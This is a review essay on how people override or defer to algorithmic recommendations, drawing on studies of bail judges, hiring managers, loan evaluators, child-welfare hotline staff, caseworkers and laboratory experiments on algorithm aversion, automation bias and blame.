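*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) avoids this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges work rotating shifts, so for people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines which judge they get. The 2023 working-paper version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges can override it for any reason. They overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

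By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or get arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. This gives a single measure for comparing each judge with the algorithm:

difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. M(algorithm) is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. The shares must match because otherwise a strict judge could look skilled just by releasing fewer people. If M(judge) is higher, the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

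Court records give M(judge), but M(algorithm) includes people whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated it in four steps:

1. Take everyone whom the algorithm would release at a given cut-off score.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among them. Chance assigned the cases, so all the judges saw a similar mix of people.
3. Plot the judges on a graph and extend the trend to a judge who releases the whole group. Her misconduct rate would be the rate for everyone in it, including those whom other judges detained.
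4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get a figure for every judge's release rate.

The trend does not need to extend far, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about the detained defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

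An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier people.

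Judges may care more about violence than about missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offence by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed at around 90%. It rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

However, these judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and that the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who question defendants and hear from both sides might learn more that isn't in the algorithm's data.

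### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for people with similar recorded facts. Experience, gender, race and political party made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it. In these comparisons, "better" covers every judge whom the researchers were less than 90% sure did worse than the algorithm, so some of them may not have beaten it.

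The better judges seem to differ from the others mainly in how they used information beyond the recorded facts. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's habits, using only the recorded facts to predict whom its judges would release. The two models performed almost equally well. The better judges did better than the model of their own habits, so what they added to the recorded facts was useful. The other judges did worse than the model of their habits.

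The other judges were harsher on people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more lenient when an official had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone's safety, even though such factors do predict misconduct. They also overreacted to hearings for defendants arrested for a very serious violent crime while on release. In the four shifts after such a hearing, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

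In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. They also set cash bail less often, and ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems more often. Some of their advantage may therefore come from choosing conditions that prevent misconduct rather than from predicting it.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found a more favourable result in parole. Reoffending fell when officers overrode an algorithm to supervise someone more strictly. But strict supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone, so the same doubt applies here, and the result does not show that the officers picked the right people.

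### Hiring managers and a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire the person they preferred.

These firms badly wanted workers to stay. The typical worker left after 99 days, the first few weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

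Hoffman and colleagues then looked at "exceptions", in which a manager hired one applicant over another with a higher rating. A manager's exception rate is the number of exceptions she made divided by the most she could have made. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Three greens lost out to that yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The maximum is 15, because if she had hired three yellows, five greens would have lost out to each of them. Her exception rate is 3/15, or 20%. The average at these firms was 22%.

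Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who were choosing from similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days for a typical worker. This suggests that managers sometimes made exceptions without knowing anything useful about the applicant, since well-informed exceptions should have led to better hires.

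Employers also can't see how rejected applicants would have done, but in this case the firm later hired some of the applicants its managers had passed over in an earlier month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red did. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Managers who made more exceptions did not get faster workers in return for shorter stays. Among about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, the estimated link between exceptions and output per hour was slightly negative and within the range expected by chance. The data rule out all but a very small gain.

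The biggest weakness is that the records show who started work but not who got an offer. If every green applicant turns down a manager's offer, she will look as if she ignored the test. The result still held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The result also comes from recruiters who did not supervise the people they hired, and a manager choosing someone for her own team, or for a more complex job, may know more about what the job needs.

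### Loan officers who noticed contradictions

An override can help even if the person has no facts that the algorithm lacks. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran an experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. According to Lu in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides improved. They were more likely to disagree, and to be right, when the factors seemed to contradict each other.

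For example, the bank's screen might rate the baker a high risk and list her perfect repayment record as a main reason. An officer who notices this has grounds to look further, even without knowing about the ovens.

The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains from overrides came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often. The useful overrides mostly approved applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly refused, without significantly increasing loans to people who then defaulted. A lender could probably get some of the same benefit by using software to find contradictions and send those cases to a person.

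Other research on lending suggests that people add value under particular conditions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used soft information, which is hard to put in a database. They added less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms or had interests that differed from the company's.

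### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the reports it flags as most serious. A software fault gave the tool some wrong data, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

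Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the investigated reports in this range, social workers accepted more than half of those scored too low for services, compared with 15% of the others.

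Staff paid some attention to the tool, since the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could catch the errors because they heard the calls themselves and could look up the family's correct records. Staff had also learned the job before there was a score. People who have always worked with one might not do as well, which laboratory experiments can test more directly.

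A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool should have shown, whatever later happened to the child. The study is therefore good evidence that people can limit the damage from a software fault, but it doesn't show that they predict better than a working tool. Staff still investigated more than half of the reports that the tool flagged by mistake, although some of these may have needed investigating for other reasons.

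### Managers who knew their staff

In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested what happens when managers have no say in a decision. Its legal analysts work on cases against companies, and a case expires if it takes too long. Managers had always assigned the cases, but in the test an algorithm assigned them by complexity, deadline and expected working time, while keeping workloads even.

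Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report on 1,405 cases handled by 95 analysts, who were randomly assigned to get their cases from either an algorithm or managers. Analysts finished 44.1% of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8% when the algorithm did. After adjustment for differences between the cases and the analysts, the algorithm reduced on-time completion by 5 percentage points, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong (p = 0.07). The researchers found no difference in fines or appeals, so there is no sign that analysts finished more cases on time under managers by doing worse work.

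Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did this much less. Most of the algorithm's disadvantage came from complex cases, though the evidence for this is weaker still. Managers also knew who wrote well and who coped with deadlines, which the agency did not record. The agency did record experience, so a better algorithm could have used it. This one could not have taken the experience of 34 of the analysts into account, because it ran before the agency had hired them.

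The managers may have done better in the experiment than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to and could give each one more thought. The experiment also did not test letting managers correct the algorithm's list. One part of the system, its suggested completion dates, did work well alongside managers. Cases with a suggested date were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time, and this benefit appeared mainly where managers had assigned the cases.

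### Caseworkers who helped the wrong people

Staff can also take a prediction seriously and still defeat its purpose. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the employment service predicted how long each new job seeker would be out of work, so that caseworkers could give early help to those likely to struggle. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 86 caseworkers, who saw the prediction for a random half of 3,183 job seekers.

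They used it to give more attention to people expected to find work quickly. These job seekers were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner. People expected to stay unemployed for a long time, whom the service had meant to help, did not get this extra attention.

The predictions were also poor, so caseworkers would have had good reason to ignore them. The predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%.

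Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If the algorithm predicts two months and the person is still unemployed after four, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong. Without a prediction, caseworkers did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so a simple preference for easy cases does not explain the result. But the experiment did not test the role of blame directly.

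An explicit recommendation may instead protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that bail judges made 40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. Arni and Körtner cite this as evidence that judges expect less blame when they follow the algorithm.

### Should everyone have the same right to override?

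People differ widely in how well they use the right to override. In the bail court, the better judges reduced misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the others raised it by 3.5 points. In the hiring study, a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers made them often (the 90th percentile).

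Giving every bail judge the same freedom to override the algorithm made the average decision worse. Taking that freedom away from all of them would improve the average but lose what the best judges add. A court could instead let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, since past performance carries over to some extent. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

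Measuring each person's performance is difficult. The 62 judges averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still couldn't estimate a particular judge's performance precisely enough to be reliable. Many banks and public agencies would find this even harder because they have fewer decisions per person and don't assign cases at random.

Counting overrides is easier, but the count is useful only in some settings. The hiring firms could reasonably limit overrides, because managers who made more of them had worse results. A limit would not help the bail court, where good and bad judges overrode the algorithm equally often, because it would stop useful overrides along with harmful ones.

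An organisation that can't rank its staff can still limit overrides to certain kinds of case. The loan evaluators helped when the algorithm's reasons conflicted, and the hotline staff helped when the score did not match the family's records. A colleague can check for either problem. A court could let any judge override the algorithm after identifying such a problem, and send cases where she simply disagrees to a second judge. The court would still need to test the rule, either by releasing some defendants whom its judges wanted to detain or by comparing judges who received similar cases.

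## Laboratory experiments: when people override and whether they catch errors

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to every case, whereas a court cannot observe how the people it detained would have behaved if released. The researcher also controls how often the machine is wrong and who sees its output. Researchers can therefore count separately how often people override a right output and how often they accept a wrong one.

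### Losing confidence in a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants predicted how well real students had done, using facts such as test scores, work experience and the quality of an essay. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants were randomly assigned to first see how their own predictions turned out, how the model's did, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus of up to $10.

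The model was the better choice. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students, and nearly twice as large in another task, ranking American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. (Among people who had watched the model win, the effect was within chance in one of the four studies that tested it.)

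In all four of those studies, seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing a person's results lowered confidence in that person in only one study, although the person made larger mistakes. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the person.

These people were reacting to errors and did not simply dislike machines, since most participants with no information about the model's record chose it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. People may therefore start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see its mistakes. This does not always happen, however. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred the output of an "expert system" after seeing it err.

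### A small right to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output a little. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, on a maths test. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between using it and relying on their own forecasts.

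| What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| *Laboratory study, 288 people* | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| *Online study, 816 people* | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

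People were much more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. They did not use the full adjustment allowed. Those who could move each forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3. People who could adjust the forecasts did better than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, because more of them used the model.

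The way an organisation limits changes to a model's forecasts also affects how well people forecast. In a similar study with the airline task, people who could change half of the forecasts by any amount often chose to use the model, but they did no better than people offered a model they could not change, partly because their changes were so large. Those who could move every forecast by a few ranks did somewhat better.

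These results fit the idea that people override partly to feel ownership of the decision, since they wanted a say and then made small changes. They also show how little power an organisation has to give people for them to feel in control. A person allowed to move each forecast by 2 percentiles could at best cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5, so their control is only nominal. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, more tolerant of errors and more likely to think the model superior. These attitudes are useful if the model is good, but if it is badly wrong, people may be content with an answer they have no power to correct.

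### Managers who overrate their own judgment

Some people keep a decision because they think they are better at it than they are. In an experiment reported in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), online participants played managers hiring one of two workers. They knew each worker's gender and scores on two short tests, and could earn £2 if the worker they hired did better at the job. An algorithm hired the better worker in 67% of cases and the managers did in 56%, but only 34.1% of managers let the algorithm decide.

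When the researchers told managers how well they had actually done, the share who delegated rose to 49.8%. The increase came from managers who stood to gain by delegating. Explaining how the algorithm worked made no significant difference.

Half of the managers still kept the decision after the feedback, which was sensible for those who chose better than the algorithm. An employer can give this kind of feedback only if it keeps the machine's original output and learns how each choice turned out. The pharmaceutical company did not keep the original output.

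### Meeting the machine halfway

A planner who reviews forecasts one by one has to decide how far to move each of them. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit that they call naive advice weighting. A person compares her own forecast with the machine's and settles on a weighted average:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × machine's forecast

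The habit is naive because she gives her own forecast the same weight, w, whether or not she has information that the machine lacks.

Suppose the soup planner always goes halfway (w = 0.5). A supermarket has just told her about a promotion on tomato soup that isn't in the software's data. She also has a hunch that lentil soup sales will be high, but no news to support it.

| | Tomato (she has news) | Lentil (she has a hunch) |
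|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 1,000 | 600 |
| Her own forecast | 1,400 | 800 |
| Her final forecast, halfway between | 1,200 | 700 |
| Actual sales | 1,380 | 610 |
| Error of the halfway forecast | 180 | 90 |
| Error if she uses her own figure only when she has news | 20 | 10 |

She follows the software too much for the tomato soup and too little for the lentil. Another fixed weight would not solve the problem. If she gave her own forecast a weight of only a quarter, the lentil error would fall to 40, but the tomato error would rise to 280. Her average reliance on the software would not reveal the problem either, because she always settles exactly halfway between her forecast and the software's.

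Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this habit by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those facts. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut the error by 34%.

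This explanation helped people see which forecasts needed changing, and seeing an algorithm's reasons helped loan evaluators in the same way. The explanation in the hiring experiment, by contrast, did not make managers more willing to delegate.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that companies ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The planner would answer "add 400" for tomato soup and "nothing" for lentil. The paper proves that this produces more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The car-parts merchants who increased profit by changing only the sales forecast had a similar role.

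### Accepting wrong answers

The people in these experiments relied too little on a good machine, at least some of the time. Other researchers have given people bad advice to see whether they reject it.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports on a European Commission experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that was not designed to be fair as one that was, so their review offered no particular protection against discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected their decisions.

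Discrimination is hard to detect in a single case. A recommendation to refuse one woman a loan may look reasonable, and the discrimination shows only when someone compares many men and women with similar finances. The professionals may also not have been looking for it. In interviews and workshops, they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that professionals needed clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

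People also accept errors they could have detected from a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

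| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how often they were wrong.

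### A diagnostic AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. In the trial, 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. They read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also did not match the recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

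Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Designers of oversight often propose this step, called cognitive forcing, because someone who has already formed a view should notice a bad recommendation more easily.

As the AI got worse, the participants' accuracy with its help fell from 81% to 58%. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy, and no evidence that it helps.

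In the group that answered first, initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so these participants made their answers worse overall by revising them. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

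After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Whether this counts as failed oversight depends on the standard. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, and the participants still classified 58% of them correctly, so they prevented many of its errors. But they would have done better without the AI. In the first block, when the AI worked well, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

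The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Experience did not affect the results. The participants had only recordings, whereas a doctor at a bedside can examine the patient and check other signs. The drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases was also unusually fast, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

### Checking less and still listening too little

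People can rely on a machine so much that they stop checking properly, yet still give its answer too little weight. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, earning a 35-cent bonus for every correct answer. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it equally likely to be true or false.

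But participants did not always follow the AI. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had always done so. They improved on the AI most when it was undecided. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, while the AI alone could do no better than chance.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of response almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The reduced effort did much less damage because it made people's own information only slightly less accurate.

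A 2023 experiment with radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring and two other researchers, pointed more to distrust of the AI. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two.

Ignoring the overlap can make someone too sure even if she gives the AI no more weight than it deserves. Suppose that, before anyone looks at a scan, disease and health are equally likely. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also estimates 80%. If the two estimates used separate evidence, she should multiply the odds:

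4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 16/17, which is about 94%

But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its answer adds no new information and she should stay at 80%. Agreement between a person and a machine therefore means little unless the person knows what each judgement was based on.

### Is the combination better than its parts?

McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), summarise two earlier reviews of how well people perform with an algorithm's help. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm. People with the algorithm did best in only 16. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.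 The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

This is a demanding standard, because help from an AI can improve a person's decisions and still leave them worse than the AI's own. The later round of the fact-checking experiment is an example:

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | about 73.3% |
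| The AI when it was confident, and people with its estimates otherwise | 74.9% |

If a hospital has to leave every diagnosis to a doctor, the first two rows are the ones to compare, and the AI helps. But if the hospital is allowed to automate some decisions, showing the AI's estimate to everyone is the wrong way to use the AI.

Newer work suggests that poor results stem partly from the kind of advice people receive. Developers usually train an algorithm to predict as accurately as possible, as if nobody would review its predictions. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that it should learn from the mistakes people make without it. For example, if managers already recognise excellent applicants, recommending those applicants adds nothing, but advice about applicants they tend to misjudge could change the decision.

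They tested this in a hypothetical hiring task in which each person made 25 decisions with advice from a randomly assigned algorithm. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. People who received its advice made better decisions than people alone or any algorithm alone. The overviews therefore don't set a limit on what combinations of people and algorithms can achieve, because they only describe how those combinations have usually performed.

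### How the same people make both mistakes

Algorithm aversion and automation bias seem like opposite faults, but the heart-sound trial contains both. Let f be the share of right outputs that people override and h the share of wrong outputs that they override. Algorithm aversion means that f is too high, and automation bias that h is too low. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so

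0.81 = 0.9(1 − f) + 0.1h

When the AI worked well, participants must have overridden at least 10% of its right outputs, even if they accepted every wrong one (h = 0). If they caught every wrong output (h = 1), they overrode about 21% of the right ones. In the last block, where every output was wrong, the same participants overrode 58% of the outputs (h = 0.58) and accepted the other 42%.

Broader healthcare research has found both problems too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust in a tool after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected.

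Part of the explanation is that the admissions experiment showed people the true results, so they knew exactly when the model had been wrong. Doctors in the heart-sound trial had to work this out from the recordings, and most did not notice that the AI was getting worse. People may therefore rely less on a machine once they learn that it made errors, but fail to notice those errors as they happen.

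People's confidence in themselves was a poor guide to whether they or the machine would be right. The hiring managers and fact-checkers overrated themselves and gave the algorithm too little influence, while the heart-sound participants lost confidence in their own judgment and relied too much on the AI.

Naive advice weighting can produce both mistakes even if confidence does not change. Someone who always settles halfway between their own estimate and the machine's will depart from good outputs and stay too close to bad ones. Telling staff to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, does not solve this, because more trust lowers both f and h, and less trust raises both. To reduce one mistake without increasing the other, people need something that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones, such as a list of the facts the machine used.

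### What short tasks with low stakes cannot show

In most of these experiments, people had little or no useful information that the machine lacked. The admissions officers, for example, worked from the same facts as the model. Such experiments show how people handle advice, but not how often a real planner has information the model lacks, or whether she would phone a customer to get it. Balakrishnan and colleagues did give people private information, but a relevant fact may be easier to recognise when a researcher has just supplied it than when a planner hears it among a dozen remarks in a week.

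The machines were also wrong unusually often. A radiologist who sees 12 errors in 40 cases has many chances to become suspicious. If a real system fails once in 500 cases, the person overseeing it may not see an error for weeks. Experiments could therefore make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. But someone who uses a system for years may learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can do in an hour.

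Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. The hiring experiment took nine minutes on average and paid about £3.10. People might check more carefully if a mistake could harm a patient, or they might choose whatever is easiest to defend. The bail judges' record shows that high stakes do not guarantee good overrides. Participants in these experiments did not have to explain their decisions to a customer or a court, and none could lose a job over them, so the experiments cannot show how people behave when they expect to take the blame.

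## Who gets the trust and the blame when a person signs

The value to a firm of having someone answerable, V, depends on how other people react to a signature. Measuring it requires studying the people who receive decisions as well as those who make them.

### Bank customers who followed the banker

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for about 73% of loans outside its training data.

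In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans on their own, then saw the AI's estimate of the risk and gave their final advice. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases, so they did more than sign. But their changes brought no measurable improvement, and their advice was about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

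In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches had €100 to invest in each of ten loans, and decided whether to invest both before and after receiving advice. The researchers paid some of them, chosen by lottery, the real result of one decision. They randomly told customers that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The two banker groups received identical advice.

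Customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans. For safer loans, it was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance.

For four of the loans, the banker's advice was exactly the same as the AI's. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they thought a banker was involved and 68% of the time when they did not. The banker's involvement made customers more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, even though she had corrected nothing on these loans.

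Customers don't seem to have expected better advice from the combination, because they followed the advice about as often when they heard only about the banker. Yang and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 87 usable participants, who all got the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Mentioning a banker raised agreement by 7.1 points, even though participants had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time. Those who were unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker, meaning they felt comfortable relying on her. Emotional trust is less certain as an explanation than the effect itself, because the evidence for it comes from a short questionnaire.

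Suppose a bank gives 1,000 recommendations and earns an extra €20 each time a customer follows one. If a banker's involvement raises the share of recommendations followed by 15.5 percentage points, it would bring in an extra €3,100. The bank should keep her if she costs less than that, even if she never improves a recommendation. On these figures, it has no reason to pay for the time she would need to check the recommendations properly.

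Customers benefited too in this experiment, and their final payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker. But that depended on the advice, which was right for seven of the ten loans in both versions. If a is the share of advice that is right, and the banker makes customers follow good and bad advice more often by the same amount, the share of right decisions changes by

0.155 × (2a − 1)

Customers make 62 more right decisions per 1,000 when a is 0.7 and 31 fewer when a is 0.4. The bank earns €3,100 in both cases. Yang and colleagues warn that having a human in the loop can lead people to rely too much on poor advice.

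### When a person adds no trust

People do not always prefer advice from a person. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a journal editors' overview, describes an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues about financial advisers who might betray their clients. Participants rejected advice from human experts, which reduced their earnings by 20%, but did not reject an algorithm's advice when the financial risk was the same.

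The editors also describe an experiment at a meal-delivery company that gave its customer service agents AI-written suggestions. The suggestions generally helped, but customers who had already dealt with a chatbot became unhappy because the agents replied so quickly that they seemed to be machines too. Keeping a person in the role to reassure customers achieves little if customers don't believe they are talking to a person.

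Attitudes may also have changed since the savings bank's experiment, which took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how they split the money. The experiment doesn't directly test the banker's role, because the choice was about generosity and nobody approved an AI's recommendation. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that customers everywhere will pay for a human signature.

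### Does a machine take some of the blame?

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether this holds when people assign blame.

In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for one group and an equally accurate algorithm for the other. The people whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units (€4), depending on who had done the work and whether it had succeeded. The table gives the average amounts,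 in units, when the work failed. All are positive because people tended to reward the decision-maker even then.

| Whose work failed | Group that could delegate to a machine | Group that could delegate to a person |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own | 8.53 | 7.29 |
| The delegate's | 12.96 | 8.26 |
| Gain from delegating | 4.43 (p = 0.041) | 0.97 (p = 0.559) |

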